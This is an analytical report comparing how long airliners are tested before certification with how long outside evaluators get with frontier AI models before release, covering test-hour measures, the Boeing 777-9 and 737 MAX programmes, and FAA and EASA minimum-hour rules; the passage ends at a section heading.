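# Test duration and schedule pressure in airliner certification and frontier AI evaluation

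## What is timed when an airliner or an AI model is tested

In airliner certification, an aviation regulator examines a new passenger aircraft and approves its design. Frontier AI evaluation tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards. In both industries, much of this work happens before customers get the product, and the maker has a target date for delivering it. Comparisons usually set a year or more of flying and thousands of test hours against the days or few weeks that outsiders have often had with an AI model. The gap is real, but the year is calendar time, the thousands of hours are a sum over several aircraft, and the few weeks are one outside group's turn with the model. Judging whether a test period is long enough requires first settling which kind of time is meant.

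### Who tests an airliner

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design, issued after the maker has shown that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. EASA's *Aircraft certification* states that no newly developed type may enter operation without one. The certificate covers only the design. The textbook *Airworthiness* points out that a type certificate does not authorise anyone to operate an aircraft, which requires a separate airworthiness certificate.

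The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases. The maker briefs the agency and applies. The two sides then settle which rules the design must meet (the "certification basis"), and the maker writes plans for showing that the design meets them, some by flight test and others by analysis, inspection or simulation. A factory review comes next, then the test phase. The type certificate follows, and then the production certificate.

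The maker is responsible for most of the testing. The eCFR's *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests* requires the applicant to make all the inspections and tests necessary to determine compliance, and to let the FAA make any inspection, flight test or ground test it needs for the same purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the maker had to complete the ground tests, show that the aircraft conformed to the design and give the FAA a report on its own flight tests before official flight tests could begin. FAA crews then join the testing. In 2026 the FAA approved a further phase of the Type Inspection Authorization for Boeing's 777X, which allows agency pilots and engineers to take part in certification flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service*.

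The FAA may delegate some of its certification work to qualified people and organisations, including employees of the manufacturers, and oversees what they do. EASA decides how closely its experts look based on risk, and they review documents in Cologne and witness tests.

### Who tests a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The term has no fixed boundary, so legislators have to set one. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a US House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The revenue threshold would be of little use in a rule about testing before release, because an unreleased model has no sales.

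Pre-release evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before the developer offers it to customers. The developer tests its own model and may also let in external evaluators. Some of these are private, such as METR and Apollo Research. Others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US developer now took part. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It added that developers frequently supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model can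 do and not only what it refuses.

A government evaluator may not be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, were informally reporting to a White House office.

An AI evaluator may receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, rather than the finished product, and the developer may go on changing the model afterwards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change so much in the last 20 business days before release that the evaluator's version no longer resembles the deployed one closely enough. In aviation, once the maker has shown that a test aircraft conforms to the design, eCFR § 21.33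 forbids any change to the aircraft before the FAA's test unless the FAA authorises it. An AI developer in a voluntary arrangement has no such duty unless its agreement with the evaluator includes one.

### Four measures of test time

**Calendar time** is the span between two dates, and most problems with it come from the choice of dates. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported that when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 Max 10 in October 2026, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy mentioned both thousands of hours of test flights and "almost 10 years". The ten years run roughly from the aircraft's unveiling in 2017 to its certification. They include repeated delays over technical and regulatory problems and were not all spent flying.

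The same caution applies to official durations. The FAA says certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and an amended certificate, which covers a derivative of an approved design, takes three to five. For the first 737 Max models, the agency counts from Boeing's application in January 2012 to March 2017, including paperwork. EASA gives the maker of a large aircraft five years to finish the project under the agreed rules, a deadline the agency may extend. The five years should not be cited as a minimum test period. For an AI model, testing time might be counted from the end of training, from the first checkpoint sent to an outsider, or from the first version the developer would be willing to release, so an announcement of "two months of testing" means little unless it gives the starting point.

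**Accumulated test hours** are the total operating hours of everything under test. In aviation these are flight-test hours, so four aircraft that each fly five hours in a day accumulate 20. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* requires at least 300 or 150 hours of operation, depending on the engines. AI evaluation has no settled equivalent. The nearest would be the total hours that copies of a model run under test, which this report calls model-hours.

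**Skilled working hours** are the time that pilots, engineers or evaluators spend preparing tests, running them and interpreting the results. For an AI model, much of this time goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, retries or further training. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may not yet have elicited it, and they need time to find out which.

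**The access window** is the calendar period in which an external evaluator can use a model before its release. It differs from working time, which also depends on staffing. For their comparison, Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator's staffing stays constant, so that longer access brings more expert hours. This assumption is reasonable within one organisation but fails across organisations, because a team of two and a team of twelve do very different amounts of work in the same window. An evaluator who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words needs fewer samples for a statistically firm result, which partly makes up for a short window. But Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators typically need more time to use additional forms of access, so a developer can't simply offer deeper access in place of more days.

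Two invented programmes show how much the measures can differ. An aircraft maker flies four test aircraft for 50 weeks, each for 12 hours a week. In the last 15 weeks, 20 staff from the regulator each work on the tests for 40 hours a week. An AI developer tests a new model for 40 working days over eight weeks, running 1,000 copies for ten hours each day. An external evaluator has the model for ten of those days, and its six staff each work eight hours a day.

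| Measure | Invented airliner | Invented AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, whole programme | 50 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accumulated test hours, whole programme | 2,400 flight-test hours | 400,000 model-hours |
| Skilled working hours of the outsiders | 12,000 | 480 |
| Access window of the outsiders | 15 weeks (nearest equivalent) | 2 weeks |

The AI developer could say that its model had more than 160 times as many test hours as the airliner, a critic could say that the outsiders did one twenty-fifth of the work, and they would both be correct. Neither figure is enough to determine whether the testing was adequate.

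Now suppose that the developer swaps in a newer checkpoint on the morning of the evaluator's eighth day. The access window is still ten working days, but only three of them, and 144 of the 480 working hours, go into testing the version closest to the one customers will use. Besides the number of days, an agreement on a test period therefore needs to state the start and end dates, how many people the evaluator can put on the work, which version they will have, and how the test period will be adjusted if that version changes.

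### Limits of the comparison

A maker that wants more flight-test hours per week needs another aircraft and crew, so total hours remain tied to calendar time. Flying also wears parts, makes seals leak and exposes faults that appear only with use. Copies of a model do not wear out, and an evaluator can run as many at once as the computing budget and the developer's usage limits allow. Model-hours are therefore easy to accumulate and a poor sign of thoroughness. Ten thousand runs of one test give a precise answer to only one question, and Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs.

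Running copies of a model in parallel does not shorten work that has to happen in sequence. A task that takes an AI agent three days still takes three days when many copies attempt it. If the test software turns out to be faulty, evaluators have to repair it before they can rerun the test. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build bespoke test software or repeat failed tests. More computing power would not give them that time. Still, two weeks with a model can yield far more data than two weeks with an aircraft, so the two periods are not equivalent.

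AI testers have an easier job in one respect, because they don't need to check each exact copy of a model. A finding about one copy holds for all of them, at least until the developer alters the model or the safeguards around it. Boeing, by contrast, must keep showing that it can build the Max 10 to the approved design, and each finished aircraft needs clearance before it carries passengers.

The legal requirements differ more sharply. An airliner cannot enter service without a type certificate, although airlines may order it long before. KJZZ reported that when the Max 10 received its certificate, more than 30 customers had ordered 1,555 of them and Boeing had delivered none. AI companies often undertake external assessments that no law requires. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the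 government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the framework in August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had not published it by 10 September.

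Practice may be stricter than the text of the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. It also reports that the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The arrangement is probably still voluntary in law, but "voluntary" may understate the political pressure. Test time depends on who has the power to extend it. The FAA can withhold a certificate until it has the tests it considers necessary, whereas an external evaluator that runs out of time under a voluntary arrangement can only put on record that it needed longer.

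New airliner types are certified years apart. Variants of one type can follow each other more closely, but they share much of a design. The FAA cleared the 737 Max 7 in August 2026, two months before the Max 10. AI developers release models weeks or months apart. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. CAISI's partnerships with developers date from 2024, so its 40-odd evaluations by May 2026 average more than one a month.

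Four weeks of testing is therefore about 1.5 per cent of a five-year certification, but more than a fifth of the interval between those two Claude models. A full year of tests, on the airliner pattern, would last longer than the model was at the frontier. Short intervals do make it easier for evaluators to carry over tests from the previous model, much as the maker of a derivative aircraft builds on an existing certificate. But those tests remain valid only to the extent that the new model resembles the old one, and checking the resemblance also takes time.

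## How long airliners are flight-tested and what fills the time

Boeing's original 777 first flew in June 1994 and was certified ten months later, in April 1995. The newest version, the 777-9, first flew in January 2020 and is still not certified as of mid-November 2026. The table gives the time from first flight to certification for six programmes, in calendar months.

| Aircraft | First flight | Certification | Months between | Test aircraft |
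|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777-200 | June 1994 | April 1995 | 10 | 9 |
| Boeing 787-8 | December 2009 | August 2011 | 20 | 6 |
| Airbus A350-900 | June 2013 | September 2014 | 15 | 5 |
| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 14 | 4 |
| COMAC C919 | May 2017 | September 2022 | 64 | 6 |
| Boeing 777-9 | January 2020 | None yet | 82 so far | 7 flown by July 2026, 4 of them dedicated to testing |

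The nine 777s carried three makes of engine, but the April 1995 certificate covered only one, so some of their flying was for later versions. The 737 MAX 8 is a derivative of older 737s, so Boeing had less to demonstrate than it would have for a new design. The C919 was the first airliner of its size from COMAC, a Chinese state-owned maker, and COMAC took more than six times as long to flight-test it as Boeing took with the 777.

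Hour totals are harder to compare than dates, because a maker may count only the flights that a regulator accepts as evidence, or everything its test aircraft have flown. Airbus reported that all five A350-900 test aircraft together flew more than 2,600 hours up to certification. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) gives figures for three recent Boeing programmes as of a single day in July 2026.

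| Aircraft | Flight hours | Flights | Average flight | Certification testing done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-7 | 686 | 441 | 1.6 hours | All flight tests |
| 737-10 | About 2,060 | 972 | 2.1 hours | 98% of flight tests |
| 777-9 | More than 4,800 | About 1,700 | 2.8 hours | 50% of planned tests |

None of these totals separates the company's own flying from certification flying. The 777-9 figure must include both, since it covers the whole test fleet, which flew for years before the FAA joined in. The 737-10 figure probably does too. Boeing gave it in July as a measure of certification flight testing, but its October release, reprinted by Investing News Network as *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family*, refers to "total flight hours".

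### The order of a test campaign

At first, only the manufacturer's crews fly the aircraft. On a first flight, the crew checks the aircraft as a whole and then system by system. The seventh 777-9 made its first flight on 24 July 2026 and spent about three hours over Washington State, Idaho and Oregon, according to Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026). Besides the two pilots, it carried systems operators, flight analysts, an instrumentation specialist and a propulsion analyst. With a new type, company pilots then widen the range of speeds, altitudes and weights in small steps, because nobody yet knows how the aircraft behaves at the limits of that range. When the pilots find a fault, engineers change the design and the crews repeat the affected tests.

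The FAA's crews join the test flights under a Type Inspection Authorization, which the agency has divided into phases for the 777-9. Each phase allows another group of tests, and Boeing must supply the supporting analysis before the FAA grants it. Flights under an authorisation can count "for credit", meaning the FAA accepts the results as evidence that the design meets the rules. Boeing may already have flown the same manoeuvre many times, and those earlier flights are included in the total flight-test hours but don't normally earn credit.

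Two kinds of flight test come late because they need an aircraft close to the finished product. The first is for ETOPS, the rules and approval that allow twin-engined airliners to fly routes far from a diversion airport. After analysis, laboratory and engine tests and a check of the maintenance programme, Boeing makes proving flights to show that the aircraft can cross oceans and support long diversions. The second is function and reliability testing, for which the law sets a minimum number of hours. Crews fly simulated routine operations in a variety of conditions to give reasonable assurance that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. The two can overlap because a long ocean flight under normal procedures uses much of the same equipment. Boeing plans to use the seventh 777-9 for both.

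That aircraft is "production-configured", meaning built like the ones airlines will receive. The fifth 777-9 is also production-configured. It will be used to test electromagnetic interference and lightning protection, according to Broderick and Flottau in *Boeing 777-9 Launch Customers Brace For More Delays*. A dedicated test aircraft would presumably be poorly suited to those tests because it carries extra wiring and measuring equipment.

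Paperwork can delay certification after the test flights end. In July 2026 Boeing had finished the 737-7's certification flights but still owed the FAA about 5 per cent of the required documents, and the certificate came in August. In September Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that the 737-10's flying was complete and that regulators were evaluating the documentation, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Shares Fall as Company Sees 777X Tests Spilling Into 2027* (2026). The FAA certified the aircraft in October. For much of that summer the main work left was paperwork, consisting of safety assessments of the aircraft's systems and reviews of how engineers had developed those systems. Boeing counted tens of thousands of pages for the 737-10, the first airliner that the FAA certified under the full requirements of a 2020 law requiring fuller documentation of safety assessments and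 human factors.

### What sets the length

The list of test conditions comes first. A condition is a particular combination to be flown, such as a heavy aircraft taking off at a set flap position with one engine shut down. Adding aircraft speeds up progress through the list only where the tests do not depend on each other's results.

Some flight tests need conditions found only in certain places. On 3 November 2026 a 777-9 landed at Alcantarí airport in Bolivia, 3,104 metres above sea level, where the thin air reduces thrust and lift, so the aircraft needs more runway. The same aircraft had already flown high-altitude tests at Toluca in Mexico in August 2024. Another 777-9 had been at Keflavík in Iceland since late October to test landings and take-offs in crosswinds, according to VietnamPlus' *Boeing thử nghiệm máy bay hai động cơ lớn nhất thế giới*. Even with the airport booked, Boeing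 has to wait for suitable wind before it can run the crosswind tests.

A fault delays testing for longer than the repair itself takes, because engineers must find the cause and design a fix, the regulator must accept the fix, and someone must test it again. The 777-9's current problem is a seal in its GE9X engine, made by GE Aerospace, that was not durable enough. GE must run further tests and certify the solution. Until it does, Boeing cannot get the FAA's authorisation for ETOPS flights, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* (2026), so the seal is delaying tests of the whole aircraft.

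A manufacturer can also add a fix for a problem found in aircraft already in service to a test programme that is still running. Boeing found that the 737's engine anti-ice system could overheat in rare conditions unless the pilots intervened. It redesigned the system and used the 737-10's test flights to demonstrate the new version, which it will also fit to 737 MAX aircraft already in service.

The regulator's review also takes up part of the calendar, and the regulator and manufacturer may disagree about who caused a delay. In October 2025 Boeing's finance chief, Jay Malave, said the company had expected the next phase of 777-9 certification flying in the third quarter. He said the authorisation was late because Boeing and the FAA were still working through the supporting analysis, as Aviation News Online reported. The delay he described could have come from Boeing being slow to produce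 good analysis or from the FAA being slow to review it. Broderick and Flottau acknowledge that the FAA's changing approach may be helping to make aircraft safe, but complain that "drawn-out deliberations" risk making the process unpredictable.

These causes can spread a small amount of flying over many years, as with the 737-7. It first flew in March 2018 and needed 686 flight hours before its certification in August 2026, fewer than seven a month. American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX-10 Deliveries* attributes the delays to the 737-7 and 737-10 partly to the grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019–20 after two crashes. The FAA's closer scrutiny of Boeing after a mid-air failure on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 delayed them further.

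### How the 777-9 spent its calendar

Boeing flew the 777-9 for about four and a half years before the first certification flights with the FAA, in July 2024. A month later it grounded the test fleet because a thrust link, one of the parts that connect the engine to the airframe, had failed. Flights resumed in January 2025, and the FAA approved the second phase of certification flying early that year.

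The third phase was late. In September 2025 Ortberg said that Boeing still had no authorisation for "a good portion" of the certification programme (Broderick, *Boeing ‘Clearly Behind’ On 777-9 Certification, Ortberg Says*). At the end of October Boeing moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge. Ortberg attributed the delay to the certification process and said Boeing had found no new technical faults (FOX 13 Seattle, *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays*, 2025). The third phase began around the Dubai Airshow in November (AvioRadar, *Boeing 777-9 moves into new certification phase despite another delay*). In its first-quarter results in April 2026, Boeing (2026) reported FAA approval for a further phase. By July it had most of its authorisations but lacked those for phase 5 and ETOPS.

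The test fleet had flown more than 4,700 hours when Lufthansa's first 777-9 took to the air on 8 May 2026, according to El Cronista's *Boeing is preparing the world’s largest twin-engine plane*, and more than 4,800 by mid-July. Boeing publishes only these round thresholds, so the difference could be anything from a few hours to almost 200. The longer record allows a better calculation:

- From January 2020 to July 2026 is 78 months. Dividing 4,800 hours by 78 gives about 62 hours a month for the whole fleet.
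- Four dedicated test aircraft did most of the flying. Divided among them, 62 hours is about 15 per aircraft per month, or half an hour a day.
- The A350's five test aircraft averaged about 35 hours each per month over their 15 months. Four aircraft at that rate would reach 4,800 hours in about 34 months.

By this rough estimate, about 44 of the 78 months, a little over half, went to waiting, repair and redesign beyond what a fast programme needs. Three of the four aircraft joined during 2020, and production-configured aircraft began to help in August 2025, but adjustments for these roughly cancel out. The A350 is also only one comparison, and it favours Airbus because that campaign went well.

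The number of flights gives a firmer estimate of time on the ground. Four aircraft over about 2,360 days make about 9,440 aircraft-days, and Boeing flew about 1,700 flights. Even if no aircraft ever flew twice in one day, the aircraft stayed on the ground for more than four-fifths of those aircraft-days. Work continues between flights, when mechanics inspect the aircraft and change equipment, and engineers read the data before they clear the next test. In July two of the four dedicated aircraft had just come out of their final lay-ups, which are planned periods on the ground to prepare for the remaining tests.

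Forecasts for the 777-9's certification moved later during 2026. In June the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, expected it "hopefully" early in 2027, as Air Data News reported. At about the same time, the date of the ETOPS tests was still unknown, according to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*. In September Ortberg conceded that some testing might run into 2027 because of the engine seal. GE's finance chief was confident that the seal would not delay entry into service in 2027, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*, and GE has since said that it has found and fixed the cause. But in late October Malave said that Boeing's financial planning now assumed certification in "mid-2027". He expected 10 to 15 deliveries that year, as aero.de reported in *Boeing stellt Airlines 2027 bis zu 15 777-9 in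 Aussicht* (2026).

In November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as "heading for yet another delay" but gave no new date. Boeing still officially targets a first delivery in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* (2026). Its customers are more cautious. Lufthansa, due to receive the first aircraft, has left the 777-9 out of its summer 2027 schedule at Frankfurt, and Emirates does not expect its first until the end of 2027, according to Flightlevel's *Emirates verwacht eerste B777-9 pas eind 2027*. Singapore Airlines still plans on 2027 but calls the certification date uncertain, according to CAPA's *Singapore Airlines confirms 777-9 delivery schedule remains unchanged* (2026).

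Boeing's progress so far is one reason for the caution. The company took 24 months, from July 2024 to July 2026, to complete half of the planned certification testing. To finish by mid-2027, it has less than a year for the other half and the closing paperwork. It would have to test about twice as fast as before, or about 1.7 times as fast excluding the months of grounding. That is possible, since more aircraft are flying, the FAA has granted most of the authorisations, and Boeing has brought another test aircraft back into use after a long pause. But the remaining tests include ETOPS, which Boeing could not decide on its own to start.

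### What a total of hours can tell

Flying many hours is a good way to find faults that occur often or develop with wear, but not rare faults. If a fault appears on average once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance of seeing it at least once in 4,800 hours is 1 − e^(−4,800/100,000), which is less than 5 per cent. A fleet of 100 airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would encounter the same fault about four times a year.

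The same arithmetic limits what a clean record can prove. If a certain failure never occurs in a test programme, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the hours flown. For 4,800 hours, that is about one failure in 1,600 hours. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to be far rarer, about one in a billion flight hours, and no test fleet could fly long enough to show that. Makers must support such a claim with analysis, component tests and backup systems, which is one reason the safety assessments take so long.

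Even the figure of one in 1,600 holds only if the aircraft stayed the same throughout testing, and the 777-9 changed. Hours flown with the old engine seal, however many, are weak evidence about the new one, but the total includes both those hours and the hours flown with the new seal.

An airliner with more flight-test hours has not necessarily been tested more thoroughly. The 737-10 flew three times as many hours as the 737-7, but the two share much of their design, and Boeing used the 737-10 to test a new angle-of-attack system that both will carry. Some of the flying that supports the 737-7 is therefore not counted in its 686 hours. Flight totals also exclude ground tests. The 737-10 had more than 1,000 hours of ground tests, and a complete 777-9 airframe has passed one full service lifetime of simulated loads in a fatigue test.

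The conditions flown also matter more than the hours spent on them. A few hours of stalls or engine failures on take-off may reveal more about a design than a hundred hours of cruise. The 737 MAX 8 completed its flight tests and received its certificate, but Boeing still had to revise its flight-control software after two crashes. The share of planned conditions flown for certification credit, in the configuration that airlines will receive, is a better measure of a test programme than total hours. Boeing's "50 per cent" for the 777-9 is closer to that measure, although the company has not explained whether the figure refers to conditions, flights or documents.

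## Minimum test hours in aviation law

The law sets no minimum number of hours for most of an airliner's flight tests. The main exception is function and reliability testing, which simulates routine flying near the end of a test campaign. The US rule, 14 CFR 21.35(f), requires at least 300 hours of it for aircraft with turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours for all other aircraft. The aircraft must complete the 300 hours with a full set of engines that conform to a type certificate. The 777-9 needs 300 hours because its engine type is new, while the 737-10 needs 150 because its engine type was already in service on the 737 MAX 8.

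Flying the minimum hours does not guarantee a certificate. Another part of the same rule allows the FAA to require more of this testing if it finds that necessary. Failures during the testing sometimes lead to extra hours. The FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2010) puts the average extension at 10 per cent, which would bring 150 hours to 165.

The European rule, 21.A.35(f), had the same two minimums in almost the same words, and the UK CAA still uses that text. The EU's reworded version has applied since 1 May 2025. It requires testing of aircraft with a pilot on board to last as long as EASA finds necessary to demonstrate safe operation, and at least 150 hours. The 300-hour minimum for new turbine engines moved to a separate point, which EASA's *Proposed AMC and GM to the initial airworthiness requirements for UAS* (2024) refers to.

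### Which flying counts

The European guidance, printed with the rules in EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, restricts which flights count towards the minimum, because a programme that flies thousands of hours would otherwise reach 300 easily. For an aircraft with a new engine type, flying counts if the engines and their associated systems do not differ significantly from the final certified standard. At least 150 of the 300 hours should be on a dedicated production-configured aircraft. Where the minimum is 150 hours, flying counts if the aircraft itself does not differ significantly from the final design. For the 777-9, hours with the old engine seal would therefore count in Europe only if EASA accepted that the new seal makes no significant difference.

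EASA also wants the flying to resemble an airline's. A substantial proportion should be on a single aircraft, flown to a continuous schedule at various airfields and in varied weather, with some simulated abnormal conditions. A continuous schedule gives small defects time to build up and shows whether ordinary maintenance can fix them quickly enough. If possible, an airline should help to define the conditions.

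Makers can still count some of their earlier flying towards the required hours. EASA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024), a memorandum on aircraft that take off vertically, such as electric air taxis, also describes the usual practice for aeroplanes and helicopters. At least half of the required hours are flown on one main aircraft. For development and certification flights on other aircraft, makers typically propose to deduct 20 to 50 per cent of the hours, because both the aircraft and the way they fly differ from airline service. A maker that flies 150 of the 300 legally required hours on its main aircraft would need about 188 hours of these earlier flights to cover the rest at a 20 per cent deduction, or 300 hours at 50 per cent. Its actual flying would then total between about 338 and 450 hours.

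The memorandum adapts the minimum to the new aircraft. In the more demanding of two categories, EASA accepts no more than 30 per cent of the required hours from flights for development or other compliance tests. An aircraft in that category with a new engine type or new safety-critical technology should run for another 150 hours, and may do so on a ground rig. If batteries power the aircraft, the maker should also agree with EASA on a minimum number of charging cycles, because flight hours are a poor measure of battery ageing. For certain drones, EASA proposed minimums of only 50 or 100 hours, depending on the risk of the operation.

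### From the 1947 service test to the Eclipse jet

The requirement dates from 1947, when the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US aviation rule-maker, introduced a "service test" for new aircraft. The FAA traces the test to a study of accidents and maintenance problems in new models. The study found that a type can have extensive difficulties when it first enters operation. The board concluded that testing for reliability before certification would probably prevent accidents caused by faulty components.

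Three years later the board exempted aeroplanes of 6,000 pounds (2,722 kg) or less. It expected people to use them mainly as personal aircraft, and experience suggested that the test's burden on makers outweighed the gain in safety. A typical light aeroplane of the time had one piston engine of under 300 horsepower and weighed less than 3,000 pounds. The government kept the exemption when it reorganised the rules in 1964 and 1965.

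By the early 2000s, manufacturers were designing jets below the weight limit, some of them more complex than airliners of the 1960s. In 2004 the FAA announced that it would require the testing for such jets case by case, through special conditions. It excluded the Eclipse EA-500, a very light jet whose certification was already under way. Eclipse Aviation volunteered to do 200 hours of testing, half before certification and half after, according to the FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), the final rule that ended the exemption. The EA-500 had a newly developed engine, and a heavier aircraft with such an engine would have needed 300 hours before certification instead of 100.

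The FAA certified the EA-500 jet in September 2006. A review team later examined 85 service difficulty reports from a period of less than ten months and concluded that most came from reliability problems separate from compliance with the minimum standards. In one year the FAA also issued six airworthiness directives (mandatory orders to correct an unsafe condition) for the jet. Yet the team found that the EA-500 had met every requirement in its certification basis. Function and reliability testing is meant to catch problems like these, which an aircraft can have even when it complies with the rules.

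The FAA then considered which of seven known problems the missing test hours might have exposed. It thought they might have revealed five: faulty pitch and rudder trim, moisture in the airspeed-sensing system, engine surges from carbon build-up, and trouble with the brakes and the tyres. It thought they were less likely to have revealed the autopilot's sensitivity to turbulence and a fault in the throttle software, because the test crews would have had to reproduce the conditions that caused them. Even a mandatory 300 hours might well have missed the software fault.

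### Costs and objections in 2011

The final rule, which took effect on 19 December 2011, extended the testing to all light turbine aeroplanes. Gliders and light piston aeroplanes stayed exempt. The FAA estimated that a typical programme of 165 hours would cost about $317,000, or roughly $1,900 an hour, and that a programme for a new design with a new engine type would cost $634,000.

The FAA based its estimate of the benefits on only one Eclipse fault, in the system that measures airspeed and angle of attack. Correcting it across the 264 aircraft registered in the United States cost an estimated $2.5 million. The FAA estimated that the testing had a 70 per cent chance of catching the fault, so the expected saving was $1.8 million, or $1.6 million after discounting.

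The FAA concluded that benefits would be at least three to six times the costs. That range uses the undiscounted saving, and discounting lowers it to about 2.5 to five. The larger weakness is that the estimate relies on one unusually troubled jet, the Eclipse, and assumes every new design has a similar fault. The case for the rule is still reasonable. By the FAA's figures, the testing pays for itself if about one new design in five has such a fault, or two in five where the engine type is also new. This calculation leaves out all other faults and any accidents avoided, so the real break-even point is probably lower.

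Five commenters responded, and several criticized the reliance on Eclipse. Aero-Cert, an aviation consultancy, called it flawed. Another commenter argued that good oversight during certification was the better remedy and that an experienced maker would not have had Eclipse's problems. The FAA replied that the requirement applies to new designs regardless of the applicant's expertise. This makes the rule easy to apply evenly, but it does not rebut the claim that experienced makers have less to gain from the testing.

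Cessna argued that if a maker fitted a proven turbine engine to a simple, well-developed aeroplane, 150 hours of routine flying would be unlikely to reveal anything that proper certification tests had missed. The FAA pointed out that Cessna had supplied no data and that some certification flying could count towards the 150 hours. It answered the complaint that the rule would handicap American makers by saying that EASA had similar requirements. That was only partly right for these aircraft, because the European rule exempted aeroplanes of up to 2,722 kg whatever their engines, and still did in 2024.

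Cessna wanted the need for testing to depend on a project's scope, such as its number of complex integrated systems. The FAA agreed that complexity might be an appropriate criterion but expected long arguments over what counts as a complex system, during which unreliable jets would go untested. It kept the criterion of engine type, which anyone can check. Aero-Cert objected that performance and kind of operation mattered more than the engine, and Rolls-Royce wanted turboprops left out, but neither persuaded the FAA.

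The exemption has since changed. The current US text, which ARSA (2025), an association of aircraft repair stations, reproduces in training material, exempts gliders and "low-speed" aeroplanes of certification level 1 or 2, meaning those with at most six passenger seats and a maximum operating speed of no more than 250 knots and Mach 0.6. The wording probably follows from the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes*, which proposed classifying aeroplanes by performance and risk instead of weight and propulsion. Small, slow turboprops that the 2011 amendment covered are therefore exempt again, much as Rolls-Royce had wanted, and speed now matters more than engine type, as Aero-Cert had argued.

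### Other fixed quantities

The law specifies an amount of testing for function and reliability flying and for several other tests, which use different units and equipment. Under 14 CFR 33.87, the maker of a turbine engine must run an endurance test of at least 150 hours, much of it at high power. The test usually takes place on a ground stand, and EASA generally does not count it towards an aircraft's function and reliability hours because a stand does not reproduce how the engine is installed in the aircraft or how airlines use it.

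For ETOPS approval at entry into service, 14 CFR 33.201 requires an engine to complete 3,000 cycles, each a simulated flight from engine start to shutdown. The engine must also complete three simulated diversions at maximum continuous thrust, each as long as the longest diversion for which the maker seeks approval. An airliner making three flights a day would need almost three years to reach 3,000 cycles. The ground test produces that wear in less time, before the first passenger flies. A maker can instead wait and rely on experience in service. For a twin-engined type, the US rules normally require 250,000 engine-hours of that experience across the world fleet.

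The eCFR's *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* requires airlines to complete at least 100 hours of proving tests, in addition to the manufacturer's certification tests, before a new type is first used in a kind of airline operation. The FAA may reduce the 100 hours if the airline has demonstrated enough proficiency, but it cannot waive the requirement to fly at least ten hours at night. Each airline must also normally fly 50 hours for every kind of operation it intends to conduct with the type. It may carry cargo on these flights but no ordinary passengers.

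| Test | Legal minimum | What runs | What the test is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and reliability | 300 or 150 flight hours | Aircraft close to the final design | Reliability in routine service |
| Engine endurance | 150 hours | An engine, usually on a ground stand | Durability under hard running |
| ETOPS at entry into service | 3,000 cycles and three simulated diversions | An engine, usually on a ground stand | Reliability on remote routes |
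| Airline proving flights | 100 hours for a new type, reducible, and normally 50 per kind of operation | Aircraft in the airline's hands | The airline's ability to operate it |

A total of these hours would be meaningless because tests on a stand and tests with an airline crew check different things.

### The time limit on an application

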